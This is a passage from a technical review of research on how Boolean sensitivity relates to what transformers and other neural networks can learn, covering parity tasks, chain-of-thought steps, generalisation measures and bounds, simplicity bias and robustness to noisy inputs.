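The other experiment tested five pretrained language models, including GPT-5, with reasoning switched off. Sensitivity correctly predicted the outcome on two of seven tasks, and C-RASP did so on six. The models failed on majority at 128 bits, although small transformers trained for that task learn it easily. So what a language model can do in one step depends heavily on its training, which a theory based only on architecture doesn't account for. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at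 this size.

### A graph search with one decision

Some researchers have used sensitivity to explain failures on tasks whose inputs aren't bit strings. One example is the path-star task, which Frydenlund studies in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. In this task, D separate arms extend from the start node of a graph. The model receives the start node, a target node at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of all the edges. It must write out that arm from start to target. The only decision is which arm to take, so guessing succeeds with probability 1/D.

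Transformers that read in one direction, like GPT models, do no better than guessing with standard training, even on a graph of nine nodes. One reason is that the model sees the correct earlier nodes during training, which gives it a shortcut. It can find almost every node by looking up a single edge from the previous node. Only the first node on the arm requires working back from the target, so only that prediction trains the model to search.

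This doesn't explain why the first node is so hard to learn. Frydenlund had earlier conjectured that the cause is sensitivity to a single token, the target. But a function can depend on one token without being sensitive in the usual sense. The function that returns the first bit is an example, and transformers learn it easily.

A link to parity makes a better case for the conjecture. Hu and colleagues showed that parity can be written as a path-star task. For example, two arms can run side by side, with each bit determining whether the next pair of edges runs straight ahead or crosses over. Tracing the path back from the target to its first node reveals whether the number of crossings is even or odd, so the answer depends on every crossing, just as parity depends on every bit.

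To test the conjecture, Frydenlund gave the model several nodes from the correct arm during training instead of only the target, so that the answer would depend less on any one token. The model could then learn the task on small graphs. But giving it a single random node from the arm worked better. Frydenlund concludes that the benefit comes from breaking the task into smaller parts, since a node near the start creates a shorter version of the same problem.

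The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations, because choosing the target at random also reduces the average number of edges the answer depends on. The answer depends on four edges when the target is four edges from the start, but on only one when the target is one edge away. Frydenlund calls the results inconclusive and still considers sensitivity a possible cause. A better test would keep the average number of relevant edges fixed and vary only whether the training data included shorter versions of the problem.

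## Why do intermediate steps make sensitive tasks learnable?

Transformers that can't learn to compute the parity of a long string in one step learn it easily if they first write out intermediate results, known as a scratchpad or chain of thought. The model generates these results one token at a time, using the tokens it has already written as input for the next.

For parity, the usual intermediate result is the parity of the bits so far. The table shows the steps for the string 10110. Each result is 1 if the previous result and the new bit differ, and 0 if they match.

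| Step | Previous result | New bit | Written result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The final result is 1 because the string has three ones, an odd number. If the answer is computed all at once, it has sensitivity 5, because flipping any bit changes it. With written steps, each step after the first has sensitivity 2, because it depends only on the previous result and one new bit. For n bits, the written steps replace one function of sensitivity n with n functions of sensitivity at most 2.

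This count treats the written results as inputs. The fifth result still has sensitivity 5 as a function of the original bits alone. But the model no longer has to detect a flip of the first bit at step 5, because the flip has already changed the fourth result.

### Bounded sensitivity at every step

Hahn and Rofin prove the same for any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. The current state and the new symbol determine the next state. If a model writes out the state after every symbol, the sensitivity of each step stays below a constant, however long the input is (Theorem 7). For example, with eight states and four symbols, three bits encode the state and two encode the symbol, so each step depends on only five bits.

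Their theorem about sharp minima then sets no lower bound on sharpness for the individual steps. To test this, they trained a small transformer to write the running parities of a string. Sharpness stayed low, with no clear rise, up to about 300 bits, whereas in their one-pass networks it was close to 1 by 30 bits. The two kinds of network differed in size and design, so the levels are not strictly comparable, but the lack of growth fits the theory.

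These results remove an obstacle to learning but don't show that training succeeds. The theorem no longer requires a minimum to be sharp, but this doesn't prove that it is flat, and gradient descent may not reach a flat minimum even if one exists. Small errors can also build up when a model relies on its own output. If each step independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the final answer for a 300-bit string is wrong about 23 per cent of the time.

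### How many steps does parity need?

Writing one result per bit is slow, so a shorter chain would be useful. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved that with hard attention, where each head reads a single position, the chain for parity must grow in proportion to the string's length. As in Hahn's earlier proof, some of the input bits can be fixed so that each written token depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the string, fixing the bits that the tokens depend on determines every written token, including the answer, and still leaves some bits free. Flipping a free bit then changes the parity but not the answer, so a chain that short can't compute parity.

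Ordinary attention can compute parity without intermediate steps, so the proof doesn't apply to real transformers. In practice, though, there seems to be little room to shorten the chain of steps. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and kept only every k-th running parity. The models succeeded up to a k of about 3, where each step combined the previous result with three new bits.

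### Learning hidden parities from their steps

There are also proofs that training with intermediate steps succeeds. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies the parity of k hidden bits out of d. When the bits are written as +1 and −1, their parity is their product, which can be broken into a tree of smaller products. If the hidden bits are w, x, y and z, the steps are wx, yz and then (wx)(yz). A parity of k bits takes k − 1 steps.

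The one-layer transformer only has to learn which two earlier tokens to combine at each step. If attention puts half its weight on each token, their average is 1 or −1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. A fixed feedforward function then maps 1 and −1 to 1, and 0 to −1, which gives the product of the two tokens.

If training supplies the correct earlier steps (teacher forcing), a single gradient update is enough to learn the task with slightly more than d² examples, up to a constant factor. Attention starts out spread evenly, so the gradient includes a term for every pair of earlier tokens. Each term measures how often the pair's product matches the correct value of the step. The right pair always matches, while other pairs match about half the time, so the update increases attention to the right two tokens.

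There are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 hidden bits out of 64. With intermediate steps, the model chooses from at most 4,371 pairs at each one.

Kim and Suzuki tested this case with 100,000 examples:

| What training scored | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | none | output stayed near 0 for every string |
| All steps | none | steps improved, final answer did not |
| All steps | correct earlier steps supplied | solved |
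| All steps | a filter blocked later steps until the model had learned the earlier ones | solved |

The first network also ran 31 times on its own output, so it could have produced every intermediate result. It failed because nothing in its training indicated what those results should be. The second network shows how errors in early steps can ruin later ones. Kim and Suzuki prove that log₂ k updates are enough for a version of the fourth network that also rounds the weights, which means five updates for 32 bits.

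They also prove that learning takes longer without scored steps, but the guaranteed slowdown is modest unless the number of examples is exponential in d. With d^15 examples, for instance, the theorem only rules out success in fewer than about d updates, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Learning guarantees for full parity

Full parity depends on every bit, so the model doesn't have to find which bits matter. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to solve full parity with intermediate steps, again using teacher forcing. It also shows that a transformer trained on another task, called even pairs, can solve parity without further training. Even pairs amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols of a string match, which is the same comparison as one step of the running parity. Applying the trained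 network repeatedly therefore gives the parity of the whole string.

In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) compare full parity with and without intermediate steps. They assume the learner has found weights that fit all the training examples and are no larger or sharper than those of a transformer they designed by hand. Under this assumption, Theorem 7 bounds the error of a model that writes the running parities, and Theorem 8 bounds that of one that answers in one pass.

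Both bounds fall exponentially with the number of examples once there are enough of them. Their formulas imply that, ignoring constants and one term with only a loose bound, the number needed for strings of T bits grows roughly as (log T)² with intermediate steps and as T⁶ without them. If the number of examples stays fixed, the bound without steps grows exponentially with T. Lintilhac and Shaikh describe the bound with steps as growing linearly, but this leaves out terms in the exponent that also increase with T.

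The comparison favours intermediate steps, but a weaker guarantee for one-pass models doesn't prove that they do worse. The result also assumes that training has already found a solution, so it covers only how well that solution generalises. Finding one is the main difficulty, because transformers trained on full parity often can't fit even the training examples.

### Steps that disappear after training

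A model can learn a task with intermediate steps and later answer without them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, trained a four-layer transformer on the parity of 16 hidden bits out of 30. Multiplying these bits in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, forms a tree with eight products at its lowest level, then four, two and one.

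In the first stage of training, the model's input included all the correct intermediate results, and its first layer learned to compute the lowest eight. The second stage replaced those eight with blanks, so the first layer had to pass its own results to the second layer, which learned to compute the next four. The third stage removed those four from the input, and the fourth removed the last two.

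By the end, the input contained only the string and blanks, and the model gave the answer in one pass. After 2,000 training steps, it was right on every test string. Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer with log₂ k layers can learn a parity of k hidden bits this way from a number of examples polynomial in the input length.

A transformer can therefore compute at least some sensitive functions in one pass. Chiang and Cholak had already shown this with weights set by hand, and here gradient descent found the weights. The network needed the intermediate results only during training, to reach a solution that works without them.

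This is consistent with Hahn and Rofin's theorem, which fixes the number of layers while the strings get longer. Here the number of layers grows with k, and so do the attention scores in the proof. The solution may also not be sharp, though Huang and colleagues didn't measure sharpness. The function that multiplies two values is flat at −1, 0 and 1, so an error of 0.05 in an average changes the product by only about 0.012. Small errors therefore need not grow from layer to layer. Huang and colleagues' network suggests that the problem with sensitive functions is specific to networks of fixed depth, and Hahn and Rofin speculate something similar.

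However, much of the network was designed for the task. Training adjusted only the attention weights, while the multiplying function and the assignment of tree levels to layers were fixed in advance. A language model would also need to divide its reasoning into stages, which is harder when the problem has no obvious tree structure.

### Recurrent networks keep the result in memory

Recurrent networks learn full parity easily because they can keep the running parity in memory instead of outputting it at each step. They apply the same update to every token, so they only have to learn one two-bit comparison.

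Memory for partial results isn't enough to learn hidden parity, as the LSTMs' failures on 40-bit strings showed. The network also needs evidence about which bits to combine. Kim and Suzuki credit Wies and colleagues with proving that recurrent networks can learn hidden parities efficiently when training also scores the intermediate results.

### Depth, signal or sensitivity?

One common explanation is that intermediate steps add computational depth. Each written token gives the model another pass through all its layers, so a long chain allows a much longer sequence of operations. Some problems are probably impossible for transformers of fixed depth, but two layers are enough for parity. Extra depth also didn't help Kim and Suzuki's network when the training loss covered only the final answer.

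Filler tokens let the model do more computation in parallel but add no depth. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) found that two-layer transformers could learn parity with such tokens but apparently not without them. This would be strong evidence against the depth explanation if training had not also given hints about the parities of parts of the string. Amiri and colleagues found that filler dots helped much less than written parities, even when there were far more dots than input bits. The content of the steps therefore seems to matter more than the extra parallel computation.

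Another explanation is that intermediate steps reduce how many inputs a model must combine before it gets any signal about the answer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines the globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the total count of each symbol, reveal a useful amount about the answer. For a parity of k hidden bits, the degree is k as long as k is at most half the input length, and writing out the running product lowers it to 2.

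Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing exactly when the globality degree stays bounded as inputs get longer. They prove only that a high degree prevents learning, and only for the task of telling whether three points lie on the same cycle of a graph. They also conjecture that a scratchpad doesn't help if training gives no guidance about what to write in it, which fits the failure of Kim and Suzuki's first network.

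The previous section showed that the lack of any signal from smaller sets of bits explains failures on hidden parities better than sensitivity does. The experiment with shortened chains supports this explanation. When the model writes every k-th result, sensitivity is only k + 1, and Hahn and Rofin's theorem sets no minimum sharpness for any fixed k. But a 500-bit string has about 2.6 billion sets of four tokens and 255 billion sets of five, so each extra bit per step could make the search for the right set much harder.

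*Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) reports a similar contrast for images. A vision transformer had to find one row of four numbers in a grid and compute either their majority or their parity. It learned majority without intermediate steps but needed them for parity, and larger models needed them too. This version of majority has an average sensitivity of 2.5, compared with 4 for parity, if the four values are independent and evenly split between two classes. The gap in sensitivity is small, but a single value gives some information about the majority and none about the parity.

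Transformers struggle to learn full parity on long strings, even though the conjecture predicts that they should easily learn to beat guessing because the number of ones determines the answer and the globality degree is therefore zero. A transformer can estimate the share of ones by averaging, but because parity is so sensitive, it must then distinguish 500 ones from 501. Intermediate steps therefore seem to help with hidden parities by showing the model which bits to combine, and with full parity by removing the need to detect a tiny change in an average.

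Neither explanation accounts for how far a learned procedure extends to longer inputs. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of up to 30 bits, using a scratchpad in which each step could use only the question and the latest result. The models still worked at 50 to 55 bits, depending on the random start, but not much beyond that. Every step had the same low sensitivity and globality degree at all these lengths, but in longer strings the model had to look further into the string for the next bit.

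## Does low sensitivity explain why networks generalise?

The argument that low sensitivity explains generalisation is that many functions fit any realistic training set, but networks tend to learn one of the less sensitive ones. Since the function that gives the right answers also has low sensitivity, the network's function should often be right on new inputs too.

The first claim follows from arithmetic. The evidence for the second is good for small transformers on random bit strings and less consistent for photographs and text. Two questions remain: whether real tasks have low sensitivity, and whether a function that fits the data and has low sensitivity must also generalise. Two such functions can still disagree on most other inputs.

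### Is a good fit with low sensitivity enough?

Low sensitivity alone can't make a network generalise, because a constant function has sensitivity 0 and has learned nothing. The usual reply, that the argument only compares functions that fit the training data and so excludes constant functions, answers this objection for maximum sensitivity but not for average sensitivity.

There are at most 2^6196 functions of 20 bits with maximum sensitivity 2 or less. If one of them is wrong on more than 10 per cent of all strings, the chance that it fits m random training examples is below 0.9^m. The sum of these chances over all the functions is less than 1 per cent once m reaches about 41,000, which is 4 per cent of the possible strings. So if a network fits 41,000 random examples and its function has maximum sensitivity 2 or less, we can be 99 per cent confident that it is right on at least 90 per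 cent of strings.

Low average sensitivity does not guarantee that a function which fits the training data will generalise. Suppose the correct label is the first bit of the string. A lookup table that outputs 1 only on the training strings labelled 1 fits all the examples, and its average sensitivity is about 0.7, lower than the correct function's 1. Yet it is wrong on 48 per cent of strings.

The lookup table has low average sensitivity only because it is nearly constant. Dividing its average sensitivity by its total squared Fourier weight outside the constant term, which measures how much the output varies, gives about 9.8. A random function would give 10, and the function that returns the first bit gives 1. A network therefore needs low sensitivity relative to how much its output varies, and most experiments don't report this ratio.

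### How sensitive are real tasks?

Hahn and colleagues estimated block sensitivity for 15 language tasks and found that it was higher for the tasks in GLUE, a collection of demanding tests of language understanding, than for simple text classification. Short film reviews averaged only about 1.6, whereas a task in which every word could flip the answer would score close to the number of words in the text.

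The estimates also predicted how well simple models did. LSTMs without pretrained word representations and classifiers that use only the individual words in a text both did worse on the more sensitive tasks, and within a task they tended to fail on the more sensitive inputs. We would expect this if a model's bias toward low sensitivity helps only when the task has low sensitivity.

Sensitive tasks may be hard for other reasons too, such as needing more knowledge or having fewer training examples. The result is also weak evidence about pretrained models. RoBERTa had to do well on these tasks to supply the estimates, so higher sensitivity was not a serious obstacle for it. The preference for low sensitivity probably matters most when a model has to learn a task from that task's training examples alone.

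For photographs, the case rests mostly on common sense, since small changes to the pixels seldom change what a picture shows. Novak and colleagues consider this assumption much easier to justify than one about how many parameters a good model should have. They warn against extending it to tasks where it may not hold, such as weather forecasting.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested whether networks' usual preference for simple functions suits different tasks. They attribute this preference to the ReLU activation, and they searched automatically for better activation functions for each task. On images, the search returned almost exactly ReLU or GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU. On several other tasks, it found activations that made the network prefer more complex functions and improved its performance.

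Tabular data is one of the exceptions. Age, for example, might affect the outcome only through a sharp cut-off at 65, and a network biased towards gradual changes will tend to blur that cut-off.

These results count against low sensitivity as a general explanation of why networks generalise. They support the narrower claim that low sensitivity helps on tasks whose correct answers also change slowly with the input. However, Teney and colleagues measure complexity more broadly than sensitivity, and they think the field still needs better ways to describe networks' biases.

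### Do less sensitive networks do better on new data?

Novak and colleagues ran the first large test in 2018, training 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They drew each network's settings at random. The settings covered 1 to 65,536 units per layer, up to 65 layers, five activation functions, five optimisers and a range of learning rates, batch sizes and starting weights.

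The analysis included only networks that had fitted the training set perfectly or almost perfectly, 2,160 on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 on CIFAR-100. Networks with a smaller average Jacobian norm at the test images had a smaller generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Parameter count would have been a misleading guide to generalisation, because the best network on CIFAR-10 had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data.

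They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting. The gap and the Jacobian norm were both smaller with true labels than with random ones, with ReLU than with an activation that levels off, and when each training step used a small batch instead of the whole training set. Training on shifted and flipped copies of the images also reduced both.

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020) extended the comparison to convolutional networks in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*. They added weak noise to every pixel, averaged the resulting changes in the raw class scores, and used the variance of that average as their sensitivity measure, S. Across several network designs trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the logarithms of S and of the test loss had a correlation of 0.97.

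They also derived a rough formula to explain this. Squared test loss includes bias, the error of the average prediction over many training runs, and variance, which measures how much the runs disagree. If the weights were independent random numbers, a network would amplify noise and real inputs by the same factor, so S and the variance would rise together. If the bias is also close to zero, the test loss is roughly proportional to √S.

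Both assumptions can fail. Training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data, and networks that fit 1,000 photographs perfectly can still make the same mistakes on new photographs. Forouzesh and colleagues call the approximation crude and are surprised by how well it matches.

The correlation was weaker in a comparison of VGG networks (an older convolutional design) and ResNets with test accuracies of up to 87 per cent. The table shows how well four measures predicted test loss for these networks.

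| Measure | Correlation before softmax | Correlation after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Output sensitivity, S | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.41 | 0.12 |

The Jacobian norm after softmax, the measure that worked best in 2018, came last. This is probably because Novak and colleagues were predicting accuracy, while Forouzesh and colleagues were predicting loss, which also depends on how confident the network is.

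### Could confidence explain the correlations?

Suppose a network's raw scores all change at similar rates when the input changes. Novak and colleagues show that the part of the Jacobian belonging to the correct class then has a norm roughly proportional to

p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. An image that leaves the network undecided therefore contributes about 25 times as much to the average as one it classifies with near certainty.

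The average Jacobian norm may then mostly reflect how often a network makes low-confidence predictions on test images. Networks that do this often also tend to make more mistakes, so the norm would correlate with test error even if all the networks' raw scores were equally smooth. Comparing only networks that fit their training data doesn't solve this, because their confidence on new images can still differ.

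The formula also predicts a low norm when a network is confidently wrong, since p(1 − p) is about 0.01 whether p is 0.99 or 0.01. Novak and colleagues found such cases. Some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, although the images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified.

Measuring S before softmax avoids this problem, but S then depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling the scores multiplies S by four and roughly doubles the loss on images that the network confidently misclassifies. Differences in scale alone could therefore produce a correlation between S and test loss.

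Forouzesh and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits using temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a constant to make its confidence better match its accuracy.

| Correlation between S and | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Share of wrong answers | −0.76 | 0.09 |

Before scaling, the more sensitive networks made fewer mistakes, and afterwards sensitivity was almost unrelated to mistakes. The experiment was small and used an easy dataset, but the result is a serious problem for using S to explain generalisation, which usually means getting new answers right. Forouzesh and colleagues say that their correlations don't show that sensitivity causes anything.

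### Effective degree

A more recent measure looks at larger changes to the input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, pick two examples from the data, blend gradually from one to the other and record the network's output along the way. They fit a polynomial to this curve, written as a weighted sum of standard curves of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. If cₖ is the weight on the curve of degree k, the effective degree is

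ED = Σₖ k · |cₖ|,

averaged over many pairs of examples. Average sensitivity on bits has almost the same form, with squared Fourier weights in place of |cₖ|.

For example, an output that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 has an effective degree of 0.5. A cubic curve that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again has an effective degree of 1.5. The two agree at both ends, so they differ only between the examples.

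Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay. Effective degree correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than the size of the weights or either of two measures of sharpness did. They then examined versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet. Versions with a higher effective degree had larger gaps, whereas sharper versions had smaller gaps.

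This adds to Mason-Williams and colleagues' evidence that flatness doesn't reliably track test accuracy. It doesn't refute the argument about sensitivity, because flatness is only one possible reason why networks learn less sensitive functions. It is a bigger problem for any theory that derives good generalisation directly from flatness.

One version of effective degree divides by Σ|cₖ|, so doubling the raw scores doesn't change it, which partly addresses the worry about confidence. But Zhang and colleagues report whichever version correlated best, so their main results don't show how much the correlation depends on that choice. They gave the sharpness measures a similar advantage by trying several sizes of parameter change.

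They also followed a small transformer as it learned to divide modulo 97, another task that produces grokking. Effective degree rose while the network memorised, peaked around the time validation loss dropped, and then fell. In Vasudeva and colleagues' modular addition experiment, however, sensitivity had been falling for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. The results may differ because the two measures capture different things, but the tasks and training also differed.

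### What happens when training penalises sensitivity?

Correlations can't show whether low sensitivity causes good generalisation. A better test is to reduce sensitivity during training and see whether accuracy on new data improves. Zhang and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 87.80% |
| Penalty on the Jacobian norm | 87.81% |
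| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 87.85% |
| Mixup (training on blended images with blended labels) | 88.83% |
| Penalty on effective degree | 90.00% |
| Penalty on effective degree, with true labels at both ends | 90.82% |

The Jacobian penalty directly targets sensitivity to small changes in the input, and it made no difference even at the best of five strengths. If low local sensitivity were the main reason this network generalises, we would expect the penalty to help. Penalising bends in the output between pairs of images did help, so smoothness over larger distances may matter more.

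The network also has to be smooth near real data. When Zhang and colleagues used random noise instead of photographs as the end points, accuracy was 87.31 per cent and the benefit disappeared. This fits the problem with the lookup table, which looks simple when we average over all inputs but has learned almost nothing.

The benefits were smaller elsewhere. On ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent with one training recipe and from 74.4 to 75.0 per cent with a better one. On three language tasks, the improvements were under one point, less than the typical variation between runs. The penalty roughly doubles the computation needed for training because the network also has to process the blended inputs.

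### A generalisation bound for transformers

Lintilhac and Shaikh proved a bound on test loss that depends on the Fourier expansion of the target function. Their target is a weighted sum of ω parities, each over D of the T input bits, so its average degree is at most D. If its outputs are ±1, its average sensitivity is also at most D.

The proof uses a method called PAC-Bayes. If adding random noise to a network's weights barely raises its training loss, and the weights aren't far from a distribution chosen before training, PAC-Bayes guarantees that the noisy network's test loss is also low.

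To apply this, they designed a transformer that computes the target. Its first attention layer averages the bits in each parity, its feedforward network turns each average into a parity, and its second attention layer adds the parities up. They calculated how sharp this solution is and how large its weights are. As in their work on full parity, they assumed that training finds a perfect fit that is no sharper and no larger than theirs. Up to constants, with probability 1 − δ, the test loss is at most

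σ²(ωD³ + P) + Σ · √( ( (D³ + ωD·log²T)/σ² + log(1/δ) ) / m ).

Here m is the number of examples, σ is the size of the noise in the weights, and Σ reflects how much the loss varies between inputs. P is the extra sharpness when the weights are noisy. More noise raises the first term and lowers the second, so an intermediate value of σ gives the best guarantee.

Higher degree makes both terms worse because the feedforward network must switch its answer more often as the average changes, which requires larger weights and a sharper solution. If we ignore P, the number of examples needed for a given loss grows in proportion to ωD³(D³ + ωD·log²T). For a single parity over many bits, doubling D multiplies that number by about 64.

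Lintilhac and Shaikh tested the assumption on small transformers with one attention head and no layer normalisation. The trained networks were about 100 times less sharp than the hand-designed one and had far smaller weights. The measured gap between training and test performance grew with D, and grew faster when ω was larger, as the bound predicts. But they could not get the networks to learn parities of more than five bits.

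Even for a toy problem with ten parities of two bits each on 20-bit strings, the bound gives a useful guarantee only with about two billion examples, and only about a million such strings exist. Replacing the formula for P with a measured value reduces the requirement to 8,192 examples or fewer, but the result is no longer a complete proof because the measurement covers only a sample of ten functions. Lintilhac and Shaikh think a better analysis could tighten the formula.

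The bound cannot be computed for real models, because nobody knows the Fourier expansion of a target function such as whether a photograph shows a cat. It also relies on flatness, which was associated with larger generalisation gaps in the CLIP experiments. The bound is still useful because it shows, for one precise setting, how a high-degree target could make good generalisation harder to guarantee.

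### Simple functions and simple classes of functions

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) raises a philosophical objection to explanations of this kind. Classical learning theory proves that if a learner can only choose from a limited class of functions, its training error will probably be close to its true error. The limit is on the class, so individual functions in it can be as complicated as we like.

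Large networks can memorise random labels, so their class isn't limited in the way this theory requires. Many researchers now say that networks generalise because training finds a simple function among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to good generalisation in the way the classical theory does for classes of functions. They argue that calling this preference for simplicity "Occam's razor" hides a large assumption about which functions are likely to be right.

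*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains how a network could favour simple functions. The number of functions with a description K bits long grows like 2^K, but random networks are biased towards short descriptions strongly enough to cancel this growth. This explanation does not show whether the correct function is simple.

Sensitivity, like other measures of simplicity, depends on how we encode the input. Suppose we replace each bit of an n-bit string with the parity of all the bits up to and including it, which loses no information. The parity of the original string is now the last bit, so its sensitivity falls from n, the maximum, to 1. But each original bit after the first now depends on two of the new bits, so its sensitivity rises from 1 to 2.

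The objection has a good answer for maximum sensitivity. The earlier calculation for 20-bit strings gives a classical generalisation guarantee, because functions with maximum sensitivity 2 or less form a small class. The guarantee holds even if the network could have learned a function outside the class, provided we can check that it didn't. However, experiments measure average sensitivity, and the lookup table shows that no such guarantee exists for it.

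Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to fill the gap. One could assume that the world is simple, that people collect and label data in ways that make it simple, or that particular kinds of data have a structure that suits the networks. The argument about sensitivity works best as a claim of the third kind, because researchers can estimate how sensitive a task is and check whether a preference for low sensitivity helps on that task. The argument is then no longer a general principle of learning, and the results on images and tables suggest that it shouldn't be treated as one.

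### When the wrong rule is also simple

Low sensitivity may narrow the range of functions that a network could learn from its training data without determining which one it learns. Zhang and colleagues built images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to determine the label. Networks trained with and without their penalty both scored above 99.8 per cent. When the researchers scrambled the digits, both fell to about 48 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Scrambling the photographs had no effect. The networks had learned to use only the digits, which were easier to learn and were enough to label the training images correctly.

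Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that the amount of training data determines which rule a network learns. They model the network as choosing the rule p with the lowest total cost,

L(p) + N · e(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and e(p) is the number of bits that the rule's imperfect predictions waste on each label.

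Suppose that digits come in colours that partly predict their labels. A rule based on colour might take 50 bits to describe and waste 0.3 bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The shape rule uses fewer bits in total once there are more than 9,750 examples. A third rule might also use faint watermarks that reveal where each image came from, taking 20,000 bits and wasting none. It uses the fewest bits above 180,000 examples, even though the watermarks may not predict labels in images from a new source.

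In experiments with coloured, watermarked digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved through the rules in the order this model predicts. They measured simplicity by description length rather than sensitivity, but the same difficulty applies to sensitivity. A preference for simple functions can favour a misleading shortcut when there is little data, but protect the network from a complicated shortcut when there is more.

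## Does low sensitivity help or hurt when inputs are noisy?

Low sensitivity protects a network against random errors in its inputs, as long as the errors don't change the right answer. It protects much less against changes chosen to cause a mistake. If the training inputs contained errors, a preference for low sensitivity may lead the network to learn the wrong function.

### Random errors after training

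Suppose a network has learned a function g that gives the wrong answer on a share ε of clean bit strings. Noise then flips each bit independently with probability p before the network reads the string, but the right answer is still the one for the original string. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, give this bound for uniformly random strings:

error on noisy strings ≤ ε + p · as(g),

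where as(g) is the average sensitivity of g.

The network g can be wrong on the noisy string only if it was already wrong on the original or the noise changed its answer. The first has probability ε. To bound the probability of the second, we can apply the noise one bit at a time. A uniformly random string is still uniformly random after some of its bits flip, so at each step the chance that bit i flips and changes the answer is p times that bit's influence. Adding these chances over all the bits gives an upper bound of p · as(g).

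The table shows the bound and the true error at a flip rate of 1 per cent, for networks that make no mistakes on clean strings.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Parity of 4 bits | 4 | 4% | 3.9% |
| Majority of 101 bits | 8 | 8% | 5.4% |
| Parity of 40 bits | 40 | 40% | 28% |

The bound is loose for the longer parity because it counts every flip as harmful, even though pairs of flips cancel out. The true error is the probability of an odd number of flips, (1 − 0.98⁴⁰)/2.

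Vasudeva and colleagues prove a similar bound using the maximum sensitivity s. At a flip rate of p, noise changes the answer with probability at most ½(1 − (1 − 2p)^(s²)). This follows from Huang's theorem that a function's degree is at most s². For s = 3 and a flip rate of 1 per cent, the bound is 8.3 per cent. The bound from average sensitivity is at most 3 per cent for the same function, because the average can't exceed the maximum.

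Both bounds measure how often the network's answer changes, and a change is an error only if the right answer stays the same. If someone types 17 + 25 as 18 + 25 by mistake, a network that ignores the changed digit gives the intended answer, but it gives the wrong answer to someone who wants the sum of 18 and 25.

### Corrupted photographs

Vasudeva and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test photographs with 14 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur, simulated weather and digital faults. People can still recognise the objects in the damaged photographs. Two vision transformers were more accurate than two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, on almost every kind of damage.

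The transformers' advantage on noisy images is unsurprising, since the researchers measured sensitivity by adding noise. The transformers also did better on several kinds of weather and digital damage, which look nothing like noise. Lower sensitivity may not explain these gains, though, because architectures differ in many other ways. Most of this damage also affects the whole image, where the measured gap in sensitivity was much smaller than with noise in a single patch.

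A better test keeps the architecture fixed. Vasudeva and colleagues trained the small vision transformer with two methods designed to lower its sensitivity. The first added training images with weak noise across the whole image and kept the original labels. The second used their penalty on sensitivity to noise in a random patch. Both methods lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on damaged images, mainly those with noise or blur.

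Lowering a transformer's sensitivity therefore seems to make it more robust, at least to damage of a similar kind. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of low sensitivity from that of training with noisy images, because both methods used them. It also gives little evidence that low sensitivity explains the transformers' advantage on weather and digital damage, where the gains were smaller.

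### Changes chosen to cause a mistake

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a network give the wrong answer. A network can be almost unaffected by random noise and still have adversarial examples close to nearly every input.

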